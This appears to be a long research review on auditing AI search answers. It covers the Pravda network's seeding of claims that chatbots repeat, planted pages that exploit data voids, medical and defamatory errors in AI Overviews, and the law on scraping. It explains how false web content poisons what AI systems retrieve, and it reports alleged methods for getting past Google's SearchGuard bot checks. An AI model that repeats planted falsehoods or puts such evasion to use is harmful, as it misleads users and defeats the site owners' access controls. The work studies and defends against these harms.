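If 2% of answers concerned data voids and someone had planted content in 1% of those cases (both figures are invented), a 32.4% success rate would affect about 65 answers per million. Live tests estimate only the success rate. Estimating how often someone has planted content requires looking for planted pages in the results of real searches. *GEO-Flag* (2026) comes close, looking for optimised pages in the results of 1,000 real searches, but honest businesses also optimise their pages, so its detector can't show which pages are deceptive.

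### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known test of a real campaign examined Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites mostly repeat material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios also reports a warning from the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots instead of people. The Decoder reports that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which makes little sense if human readers are the target.

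Writing for NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard presented each of 15 false claims to the chatbots as an innocent question, a leading question and a malign request of the kind a propagandist might make. Of the 450 answers, 48% debunked the claim and 18% gave no real response.

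Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times per chatbot in each city. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 8% of answers, but most of those answers also warned readers or debunked the claim. Only 1% of all answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

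Much of the disagreement may come from which questions were asked. A third of NewsGuard's questions were malign requests, which ordinary users seldom make. The overall rate of 33.55% amounts to 151 answers, almost the same as the number of malign requests, so readers can't tell from the total alone whether ordinary questions were risky. Sadeghi told DW that innocent and leading questions also produced false answers. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its grading rules, and that it counted some claims as repeated even though the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. Without the answers, outsiders can't check how often that happened.

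The two sides also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard described the results as a sign that the network was "grooming" AI models, meaning that it flooded the web with falsehoods so that models would absorb or retrieve them. Alyukov and colleagues instead blame data voids, and the pattern of links supports them:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
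| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims matching Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The chatbots linked to Pravda only when the question was narrow, but the reassuring result for well-covered subjects is based on just three questions. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to do so. In the other 17, the chatbots may have picked up the claim elsewhere or made it up. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

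A campaign's claims can also reach a chatbot through other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. If a chatbot repeats a Pravda claim from Wikipedia, an auditor who counts only links to Pravda will miss it.

A data void can explain why a deliberate manipulation campaign works, so the two aren't really rival explanations. Lawfare argues that propagandists exploit voids by repeating unusual terms across many fringe sites. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that Pravda would then concentrate on obscure stories instead of copying everything. Pravda's mass copying is weak evidence about intent, because it takes little effort and will fill some voids by accident.

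Neither study had the control needed to tell whether Pravda changed the answers. An auditor could pair the network's claims with equally obscure falsehoods it never published, and compare how often chatbots repeat each set. Archived answers from before the campaign would also help, although the models have changed since then.

### The man who posed as a 49ers player

In August 2026 US prosecutors charged Daejon Love and an alleged accomplice with wire fraud and conspiracy. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports the allegation that Love met women through dating apps, posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player or a Swiss property investor, and persuaded them to put money into nonexistent investments. Prosecutors identified 26 victims and put the losses at about $1.3 million. *FBI Alleges 35 Additional Victims in Fraud Case Against Fake 49ers Player*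 (Ruskin, 2026) reports that the FBI had identified 35 more alleged victims by late September.

Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document saying that because of Love's social media posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". Love also allegedly posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the team.

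This is a real data void, not one invented for a test. The 49ers had no reason to publish a page saying that an unknown man didn't play for them, so the only evidence against the claim was that his name was missing from the team's roster. An AI system could have checked the roster, but a search for Love's name would mostly find pages that mentioned him.

The case is weaker evidence of deliberate manipulation than the word "poisoned" implies. The quoted passage identifies the false posts as the cause but doesn't state that Love wrote them to influence Google's AI. The posts also served to impress the women directly. Prosecutors say the scheme began in February 2022, before AI Overviews existed, and involved fake account balances and calls with a supposed financial adviser. According to the document, search engines also repeated the claim, so the claim might have misled the women without any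 AI answer. The document doesn't state how many of them saw or relied on an overview.

### What search companies do about it

Google's spam policy explicitly covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) reports that Google added this wording on 15 May 2026 to clarify existing rules. Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and may lower a site's ranking or remove it from search results. The policy gives no figures for how much planted content Google catches or how long that takes.

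Penalising a website works best when the whole site is deceptive. Google can easily drop a fake review site, but it can't sensibly drop Instagram because one user falsely claims to play for the 49ers. It has to assess the individual post, and a false post about an unknown person can look much like a true one.

Researchers have proposed defences that assess each page before the model uses it. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), the AI system decides whether to keep a page as evidence, use it only as a fallback or discard it. Martinez describes another defence, which compares the retrieved documents with one another. It cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80%, but is likely to be weakest in a data void, where there may be no reliable documents to compare them with. Strict filters can also hurt small businesses, because a new company's honest description of its only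 product may look like planted content.

A simpler response is to warn users when little reliable information exists about their query. Alyukov and colleagues report that search engines show warning banners for some data voids, but inconsistently, and that little is known about whether chatbots do the same.

Companies also fix cases that attract publicity. Several chatbots corrected their answers about bixonimania after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026. A commentary from UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, describes testing ChatGPT and Copilot with two false claims that NewsGuard had identified. Both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. Two claims are far too few to show a general improvement, and the companies may have corrected only those answers. Auditors therefore need to invent new false claims for each round of tests.

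### Is it ethical to publish false pages?

A live test adds false information to the web, where people unaware of the experiment may find it. The ten-subject test limited the risk by excluding sensitive subjects and using invented names, since a false belief about a food that doesn't exist is unlikely to hurt anyone.

The bixonimania experiment was riskier, although the team left plenty of clues that the disease was invented. In the reports, they thanked a colleague aboard the Starship Enterprise, and at least one report included the words "this entire paper is made up". Other scientists cited the work anyway, and in March 2026 the medical journal *Cureus* retracted a paper that had done so. Someone with a real eye disease could also have accepted the invented diagnosis and put off seeing a doctor. But the experiment exposed a weakness in medical answers that a test about hot dogs could not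 have shown.

Auditors can reduce the danger by getting an ethics review, choosing subjects nobody needs to make decisions about, and removing the pages promptly. But removal doesn't fully solve the problem, because other sites may have copied the pages and AI companies may have collected them for training. The preprint server took down both bixonimania reports, but the citations to them remained. Even a harmless test may break Google's rules, since its ban on trying to manipulate AI responses could, if read literally, cover research pages.

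To test dangerous subjects, researchers can add false documents to a private copy of search results and keep them off the public web. But a private system may lack the filters that Google or OpenAI apply to health and elections. Researchers could partly check for this by testing the same harmless made-up claims in both the private system and the live products. If the private system repeated them twice as often, it would probably also overstate how often the live products repeat false claims about drug doses, though not necessarily by the same factor.

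## Do the answers harm people, and how would an audit show it?

A wrong drug dose in an AI search answer injures someone only if that person reads it, believes it and takes that dose. Auditors have found many answers that could hurt people, especially about health. They know much less about what readers did after seeing the answers, because saved answers don't include that information.

### Pregnancy and baby care

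In April 2025 Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care on Google from a New York address. The questions came from ORCAS, a collection of real Bing searches, though the researchers reworded some. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions.

For 322 questions, the page also had a featured snippet, a passage that Google quotes from a single website and displays in its own box. Graders compared the two answers and found 32.3% of the pairs inconsistent:

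| Kind of inconsistency | Share of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 1.8% | Lunch meat is generally safe in pregnancy, or it isn't |
| Different numbers | 18.7% | Baby acne clears up within weeks or months, or within days to a couple of weeks |
| Other mismatch | 11.8% | Ice cream is fine if it is pasteurised and has no raw egg, or fine like any other sugary treat |

The direct contradictions are the most worrying, but there were only about six. Some of the number mismatches barely conflict. For example, the overview gave about six months as the age when babies can start eating cereal, while the snippet listed cereal among the foods that babies of seven or eight months can eat, and both can be true.

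Even a direct contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. On lunch meat, the overview was less cautious than the snippet, although it recommended heating the meat. On feta cheese, the overview warned of danger, while the snippet called it safe. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, which can cause a miscarriage, so the right answer depends on whether the milk was pasteurised.

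Hu and colleagues also looked for safeguards, meaning advice to consult a doctor or another health professional. They found them in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. But they acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which searches need one, and few parents need a doctor to tell them how long baby acne lasts. A more useful measure would be:

missing-warning rate = answers that need a warning and lack one ÷ answers that need one

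The 11% figure doesn't show how often a needed warning is missing. Suppose 11 answers in 100 have a warning, and all 11 need it. If 15 of the 100 need one, the missing-warning rate is 27%. If 60 do, it is 82%. Some evidence suggests that Google adds warnings where the risk is higher. When the researchers asked yes-or-no safety questions in several wordings, between 13% and 21% of overviews had an explicit warning, compared with at most 9% for the ordinary question types.

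Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a question did not significantly change whether the overview stressed benefits or harms. This is mildly reassuring, though with 118 questions in three wordings, the test could have missed a modest effect.

The page code also contained 157 overviews that Google had hidden from users. About 16% of these were largely irrelevant to the question, compared with 1% of visible overviews, and the hidden text often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. Google therefore seems to generate some answers and then suppress them. An auditor who extracts text from the code without checking whether it appears on screen would report harmful answers that users never saw.

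### Dangerous medical advice

In January 2026 *The Guardian* asked doctors and health charities to review overviews. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because patients who can't keep their weight up may be too weak for treatment. Other overviews listed "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for factors such as age and sex, so someone with serious liver disease could have concluded that they were well.

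These findings are stronger than an inconsistency or a missing warning, because experts identified a specific mistake and the injury it could cause. But reporters who look for bad answers can't estimate how common they are. Google removed the overviews for two searches about normal liver test results, but the newspaper then found that slightly different wordings still produced them, so removing answers one search at a time doesn't protect people who word the question differently.

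### Conspiracy theories

Three Australian researchers, Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, collected Google results on two conspiracy theories for a week in January 2026. Believers in "chemtrails" think the trails behind aircraft are part of secret weather-control programmes. "15-minute cities" began as an urban planning idea, but some people now see it as an elite plot to monitor and control residents. The researchers used ordinary searches and ones that hinted at belief in the theory, such as "15 minute city segregation".

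In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Ramsay (2026) reports the researchers' finding that overviews rarely mentioned the chemtrails theory and generally rejected conspiracy claims about both chemtrails and 15-minute cities. But the overviews often did little more than label a theory misinformation, without explaining why it was wrong. Of the overviews on 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

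Chemtrails are a much older subject, and Google demoted problematic results about them after researchers criticised the company in 2015. Newer theories have had less scrutiny of this kind and fewer debunking articles, which may explain the difference.

The wording of the search made a clear difference here, unlike in the pregnancy study, where Hu and colleagues changed only whether a question asked about safety or danger. The Australian team added ideas like "segregation", which probably led Google to different pages. Auditors who run only short, neutral searches would miss what believers see.

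It is harder to say how harmful these overviews were. One accurately described surveillance as something critics worry about, but a reader might take that as support for the theory. The ordinary results also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Even a weak debunking at the top of the page could leave some readers better informed than those results alone.

### False accusations against a publisher

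A false answer can harm someone who never made the search. In January 2026, Google's overview for a search on a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" began with "yes". It said the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and changed its name to avoid identification, and it told readers to be extremely careful. Google's system had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam", according to *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz.

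The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google sent them to an online form, and on 24 February it asked for more information. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 28 May a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, so Google could not use the legal protection search engines have for listing other people's pages. Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could check it, just as a newspaper is liable for a front page that people read without opening the paper. They also pointed out that the publisher could not sue the linked websites over a connection they had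 never made.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and finds the court's theory of liability more unusual. The order is interim, and Connor (2026) reported in June that Google planned to appeal (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

German courts have taken different approaches. On 1 June a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about overviews that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz reports that the judges saw the text as a search format rather than Google's own commercial communication, partly because a link backed each statement. Trademark and defamation law have different tests, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) counts two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech, but the Berlin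 court doesn't fit that description.

In both cases, the judges considered whether the linked pages contained what the overview said. The Munich court suggested that Google could check its statements against those pages. Auditors already run essentially the same check, so their results could be useful evidence. It is less clear how the Munich judges would have treated an overview that accurately repeated a false accusation from one of its sources.

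Ordinary query samples usually miss such cases because they rarely include the names of small companies. An auditor could instead draw names at random from a company register and search for each one with the words that autocomplete adds to it. The auditor would also need to repeat the searches. Overviews on 20 and 26 January made similar accusations in different words, and the court held that switching off one text would not remove the risk of another. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 300 runs without an accusation to show that it now appears in fewer than one answer in 100.

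### Scoring severity

An audit identifies inconsistencies, missing warnings and dangerous advice through different comparisons, so adding them into one count of "harmful answers" would be misleading.

| Finding | What the grader compares | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Two answers to the same question | Which answer is wrong, if either |
| Missing warning | An answer and a rule about when to warn | Whether the advice itself was sound |
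| Dangerous advice | An answer and expert knowledge | Whether anyone follows it |

Hospitals grade severity by what happened to the patient. A widely used US index of medication errors runs from A, for circumstances that could cause an error, to I, for an error that may have contributed to a death. Auditors of search answers can't see what happened to the person who read the answer, so they have to predict the harm. One common method asks doctors how bad the result could be if someone followed the advice and, separately, how likely that result is. Doctors might rate the advice to mix bleach and vinegar as a weedkiller "severe" and "fairly likely".

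Whether an answer harms someone also depends on who reads it. The list of normal liver test results is harmless to most healthy people but could be deadly to a few sick ones. Graders should therefore judge an answer with a particular reader in mind, and the auditor should estimate how many such readers make the search.

Severity scores are easy to misuse because they look like numbers that can be added. Suppose an auditor scores answers from 1 for an inconvenience to 4 for a possible death. A product with 100 answers at level 1 and a product with 25 at level 4 would both total 100, although most people would consider the second much worse. The simplest solution is to report the number of answers at each level. An auditor who needs a single total can publish the weights used to calculate it. If a possible death counts 1,000 times as much as an inconvenience, the second product's total is 250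 times the first's. Readers who dispute that weight can recalculate the totals with their own.

Screening for rare dangers also produces many false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that three answers in 30,000 are dangerous, and an AI judge catches all three but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It would flag about 303 answers, of which 300 are safe. Reporting the judge's count would therefore overstate the danger about a hundredfold. But doctors could realistically read the 303 flagged answers, though not all 30,000.

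### Do people stop at the answer?

The best evidence on what readers do comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, removed every overview for 374 and sent 295 to AI Mode. When it removed an overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

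Google produced an overview for about 42% of their searches. These are the results for those searches:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary results per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that ended without such a click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38% and made searches a third more likely to end without a click. For searches that produced no overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page, but Google chooses the position, so searches with a lower overview may differ in other ways.

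People didn't report a better experience in return. Both groups rated satisfaction, quality and ease of finding information at about 4 out of 5. Those sent to AI Mode rated them at about 3, and more of them dropped out or evaded the extension.

Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the results page. In 72% of searches with an overview, the reader opened no website that might have exposed a mistake, compared with 54% when the overview was hidden. The overview accounts for the difference of 18 percentage points. The overview reduced clicks more among people over 37 and those comfortable with AI tools, so these groups may be less likely to discover a mistake.

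People who don't click a link don't necessarily believe the answer. Some may have dismissed it, and others may have wanted only a football score. Surveys suggest that many people take health information from searches seriously. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of pregnant women in which over 80% said that online information had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, and only 42% reported checking it with their doctors. These figures are self-reported and cover the whole web, not just AI answers.

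### Do answers change people's minds?

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) measured beliefs directly by showing about 2,000 people mock results pages on four disputed subjects. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. People's attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the summary they had seen. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle, which fits what Agarwal and Sen found about clicks.

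Experiments like this show that a summary can influence people, but they probably exaggerate how much it does in everyday life. Participants look at the page because the researchers ask them to, and they answer questions soon afterwards. Those who say they intend to act may not do so.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

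The 1-point result is good evidence that a slight slant in everyday answers won't reshape people's politics, but it may not apply to medical errors. People often already have an opinion on economic policy and can resist an argument against it, while someone who looks up a drug dose usually has no prior opinion and wants a number to act on. One wrong answer may be enough to cause harm.

### Linking an answer to an injury

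There are individual cases of harm. In 2025 doctors described a 60-year-old man who was in hospital with bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT and then replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months. They never obtained the conversation, so they could not establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him. In the fraud case involving the false 49ers player, it is similarly unclear how many victims relied on an overview.

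The audits described above don't close that gap for a whole population. Hu and colleagues graded answers without following any readers, while Agarwal and Sen followed readers without grading the answers or recording injuries. The obvious next step would be to run the hidden-overview experiment again and count injuries in each group. But it would have to be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the approximate size is:

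people needed in each group = 16 × average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ difference²

If about one person in 1,000 suffers a relevant injury each year, and overviews add one injury per 100,000 people, the experiment would need about 160 million people in each group to detect the increase.

Epidemiologists avoid this problem for rare diseases by starting with people who are already ill, in what they call a case-control study. Auditors could do the same with poison centres. Imagine that they recruit 200 people who searched for cleaning advice and then poisoned themselves by mixing products, and 200 people who made similar searches and came to no harm (all the numbers here are invented). If 30 of the poisoned people and 10 of the others had seen an answer recommending the mixture, the odds ratio is:

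(30 ÷ 170) ÷ (10 ÷ 190) = 3.4

Because poisoning is rare, this means people who saw the bad answer were about 3.4 times as likely to poison themselves. If the answer caused the whole difference, it caused about 70% of the poisonings among people who saw it, which is 21 of all 200 poisonings. If poison centres recorded 1,000 such cases a year, about 105 would be due to the answers.

The weak point is the assumption that bad answers cause the poisonings. Someone who already plans to mix bleach and vinegar is more likely to be poisoned, and may also be more likely to get a bad answer because they type "how much vinegar to add to bleach". Researchers would need to compare people who typed nearly the same words. They would also need the time of each search, because many people look up a chemical only after they have breathed it in.

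The study also needs the text that people saw. A browser's history keeps the search but not the overview, and repeating the search later almost never produces identical text. An auditor could run a few thousand dangerous searches every day and save the answers. If 40% of the saved answers to a search on a given day contained the bad advice, a person who made that search that day would have had roughly a 40% chance of seeing it. This estimate is less precise than a recording of the page, but it doesn't require anyone to have installed a browser extension before the accident.

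A smaller randomised experiment could test the causal assumption by measuring decisions instead of injuries. The extension would hide overviews for half of the participants. After certain searches, a short questionnaire would ask participants in both groups what they planned to do. If 10% of people would choose the dangerous option without the overview and 15% with it, the formula gives 700 people in each group. But each would have to make a search that produces a faulty answer. If one participant in 200 did so in any two weeks, the study would need 280,000 participants for two weeks, or about 11,000 for a year.

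Auditors who know that an answer is dangerous can't ethically watch people follow it. The questionnaire should therefore end with the correct advice, so the auditors would learn what people intended to do but not what they would have done. For less serious mistakes, such as the weedkiller advice that ruins a lawn, they could delay the correction and find out how often people carry out their plans.

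Researchers could also check for harm by studying what happens when Google adds or removes overviews. Agarwal and Sen describe a study that compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages as overviews spread in the United States. Researchers could similarly compare calls to poison centres in places where overviews on a subject had appeared or disappeared with calls in places where nothing had changed. Some other event at the same time could explain a difference, as Agarwal and Sen point out about the Wikipedia study. Researchers would also need the exact date of each change, which Google doesn't publish.

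## Is it legal to collect the answers without permission?

A poison-centre study would need to run a few thousand dangerous searches a day with an automated browser, which breaks Google's terms of service. This is probably not a crime in the United States, as long as anyone can open the results without a password. Google could still sue, and two federal courts have reached different results on whether copyright law can stop automated searches.

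### Breach of the terms of service

To win a claim for breach of contract, a company must show that the researcher agreed to its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. Google's terms ban automated access that goes against its robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site automated visitors should avoid, including search results. Agreement is harder to prove when the browser is signed out, because nobody has clicked "I accept". In 2024 a California judge ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner, in its case against the data seller Bright Data, because Meta's terms did not cover scraping public pages while logged out. An auditor who opens accounts to use as sock puppets has accepted the terms and is in a weaker position.

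Google may find it even harder to prove a loss, since a few thousand searches cost it very little. X has tried to avoid this problem by setting a price in its terms of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in a day. But another California judge held in 2024 that federal copyright law overrode X's contract claims over the copying of public posts, most of which belong to the people who wrote them.

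### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has. Companies can also sue under the Act if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. Prosecutors and companies used to argue that breaking a website's terms violated the Act, which is why Sandvig and colleagues worried about sock puppets in 2014.

Sandvig and several other researchers sued the government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. Two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who had worked with Hannák on the personalisation audits, wanted to test recruitment sites for discrimination using fictitious job seekers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely breaking a site's terms is not a crime under the Act. The ruling doesn't bind other courts because it came from a trial judge.

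The Supreme Court took up the same law a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a database meant only for police work. The Court held that this did not exceed authorised access, because the sergeant was entitled to open the database, whatever the motive. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether a contract can block access or only technology can.

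In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court in California decided that hiQ, a company that analysed public LinkedIn profiles, could probably scrape them without violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the profiles were open to anyone. But later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

Unlike conversations inside a ChatGPT account, AI Overviews resemble public profiles because anyone can see them without logging in. In 2016 the same appeals court found a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook through users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, so an auditor who opens new accounts after being told to stop takes a much bigger risk. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute people just for breaking a website's terms, but companies can still sue.

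### The ban on bypassing copyright locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law written with pirated DVDs and software in mind, bans people from bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work and from supplying tools or services for doing so. The claimant must show that the lock effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, that it operates with the copyright owner's authority, that the defendant bypassed it, and that the claimant suffered some injury. The claimant can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act instead of proving how much money it lost.

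A robots.txt file is only a request to crawlers. In December 2025 a New York judge rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had bypassed the publisher's robots.txt files. The judge did not consider such a file an access control, or think that OpenAI had bypassed one (Sookman, 2025). Google's SearchGuard goes further than a request because it requires browsers to run JavaScript.

### Google v. SerpApi

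According to Google's complaint of 19 December 2025 (Google, 2025), when a search arrives from a source Google doesn't recognise, SearchGuard sends code that makes the browser return information about itself and its user. An ordinary browser does this without the user noticing, but software that sends searches in huge numbers usually can't return the information, so it gets no results.

SearchGuard briefly blocked SerpApi when Google launched it in January 2025. Google alleged that SerpApi got past it by lying about the device, software or location behind a search, or by solving one challenge and sharing the resulting pass with machines around the world. SerpApi also allegedly used software to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines. Google said SerpApi sent hundreds of millions of searches a day, up by as much as 25,000% in two years.

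Google sued only under section 1201. According to PPC Land, SerpApi replied that damages would come to $7.06 trillion based on Google's own numbers and the minimum of $200 per violation. That is about 35 billion violations by a company with revenue of a few million dollars a year, and SerpApi argued that Congress could not have meant the law to work that way.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole complaint on 20 July 2026. Google had said that its results "often" come with a Knowledge Panel, an information box that may contain a licensed photograph. The judge took this to mean that only some results contain copyrighted material. Where results contain none, SearchGuard isn't protecting a copyrighted work, so the judge dismissed those claims for good. The judge dismissed the claims about panels with licensed images because Google had not shown that the images' owners authorised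 SearchGuard. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google has 21 days from the ruling to supply the missing facts.

In the same order, the judge rejected several of SerpApi's arguments. The judge held that Google could sue without owning the copyrights, and that Google had adequately alleged bypassing by describing fake browsers and shared passes.

Google filed a new complaint on 10 August. According to Search Engine Journal, the complaint described a licence that requires reasonable efforts to protect content from outside access, another that forbids third-party downloads, and a deal that bars Google from letting others extract and sell Reddit's content. Google also relied on its own privacy policy. SerpApi objected that none of these four sources mentions anti-bot technology. It added that the only specific works Google had named were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays,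 from 1921 and 1951, and that both were out of copyright.

On 9 November the judge found all four sources insufficient and called the claims about one unnamed partner "bare and conclusory" (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026). Google had until 30 November to file a third complaint. Missing the deadline would end the case for good, while filing would give SerpApi 21 days to respond (Schwartz, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026). A ruling on a third complaint is therefore unlikely before 2027.

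In both orders, the judge considered whether Google had alleged enough facts to sue under one law, not whether scraping is lawful. Nobody has yet tested those facts with evidence. The permanent part of the July order covers only results without copyrighted content, which is narrower than some headlines implied, and the order doesn't settle which results those are.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

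Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in New York in October 2025, also over Google's SearchGuard. Its theory is a little odd, because the scraping took place on Google's pages, not Reddit's. Reddit says that SerpApi bypassed SearchGuard to reach snippets of Reddit posts, and that Perplexity used them to write its answers. On 31 July 2026, eleven days after the first ruling against Google, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's DMCA claims go ahead.

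| What the claimant must show | Google's case | Reddit's case |
|---|---|---|
| A copyrighted work behind the lock | Absent from some results; possible in Knowledge Panels | Plausible for snippets several sentences long |
| The owner's authority | Not shown in two attempts | Plausible from Reddit's agreements with its users and with Google |
| Bypassing | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged, against Perplexity as well as SerpApi |
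| A right to sue | Yes | Yes |

SerpApi argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a front door that uses facial recognition to open only for residents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*. The judge also held that owners need only have authorised access controls in general, not SearchGuard in particular. Reddit could point to specific contract terms and to tens of thousands of posts that it owns, while Google's first complaint had said only that Google held licences. The November ruling makes the two courts' decisions harder to reconcile, because Google lost even though it had by then cited its Reddit deal too.

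Text that Gemini writes for an overview probably isn't copyrighted, because US courts require a human author. But the dispute over snippets still matters for AI search answers, because an overview that copies several sentences from a web page may contain copyrighted text. Auditors rarely know in advance which overviews will contain it.

### Buying answers from a scraping service

Several of the largest audits, including those by Aral and colleagues and by Grossman and colleagues, used data bought from SerpApi. Engelmayer's ruling suggests that customers, as well as the seller, could face legal trouble. Loeb & Loeb report that the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed SearchGuard, because it set the parameters and ran the queries. An academic customer also chooses the searches and the country, and sends the requests from its own program.

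A court might treat an audit differently from Perplexity's scraping. Perplexity was building a commercial product, and Reddit said it had lost licence fees as a result, which an audit is unlikely to cause. The DMCA also spares non-profit educational institutions from damages if they can prove that they didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that they were breaking the law. That is harder to prove after a widely reported ruling. At $200 each, 2.8 million purchased searches would come to $560 million in damages. A judge is unlikely to award that much against a university, but its lawyers may not want to take the risk.

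An auditor who runs an ordinary browser has a better defence. Xu and colleagues' crawler did not try to solve a CAPTCHA when Google showed one. A browser that doesn't disguise itself or use access granted to another machine does little of what Google accused SerpApi of doing. But neither court considered such a browser.

Researchers also depend on SerpApi staying in business. SerpApi (2026) said after the July ruling that it would continue to support researchers, but a loss to Reddit could make that impossible. A study that repeats the same searches every year would then lose its source. Google offers no real substitute. Its Custom Search service returns ordinary results without the overviews, and Novaknown reports that the service allows 10,000 searches a day, takes no new customers and closes on 1 January 2027.

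### Privacy law, and the rules in Europe

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a privacy claim there usually depends on state law and on whether people could reasonably expect the information to stay private. Saving AI overviews about weedkiller from a browser with no user history collects almost no private information. Data donation is riskier because a volunteer who shares a ChatGPT conversation may also reveal information about someone else, such as a sister's illness, and can't consent on that person's behalf.

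European privacy law covers much more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is already public. An overview that calls a named man a football player contains personal data, even if the claim is false. Researchers who save it need a legal basis, such as a task in the public interest, and must protect the data. They get some exemptions, including from notifying every person named if that would take disproportionate effort. The UK has kept similar rules.

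European researchers have one legal advantage over Americans when copying answers. EU law lets universities and other research organisations copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't take that right away. The UK has a similar exception for non-commercial research. Neither gives researchers a right to break a technical lock. The EU also protects databases that took substantial investment to build, but its highest court ruled in 2021 that the owner must show a threat to that investment. Saving a few thousand answers would be unlikely to pose such a threat.

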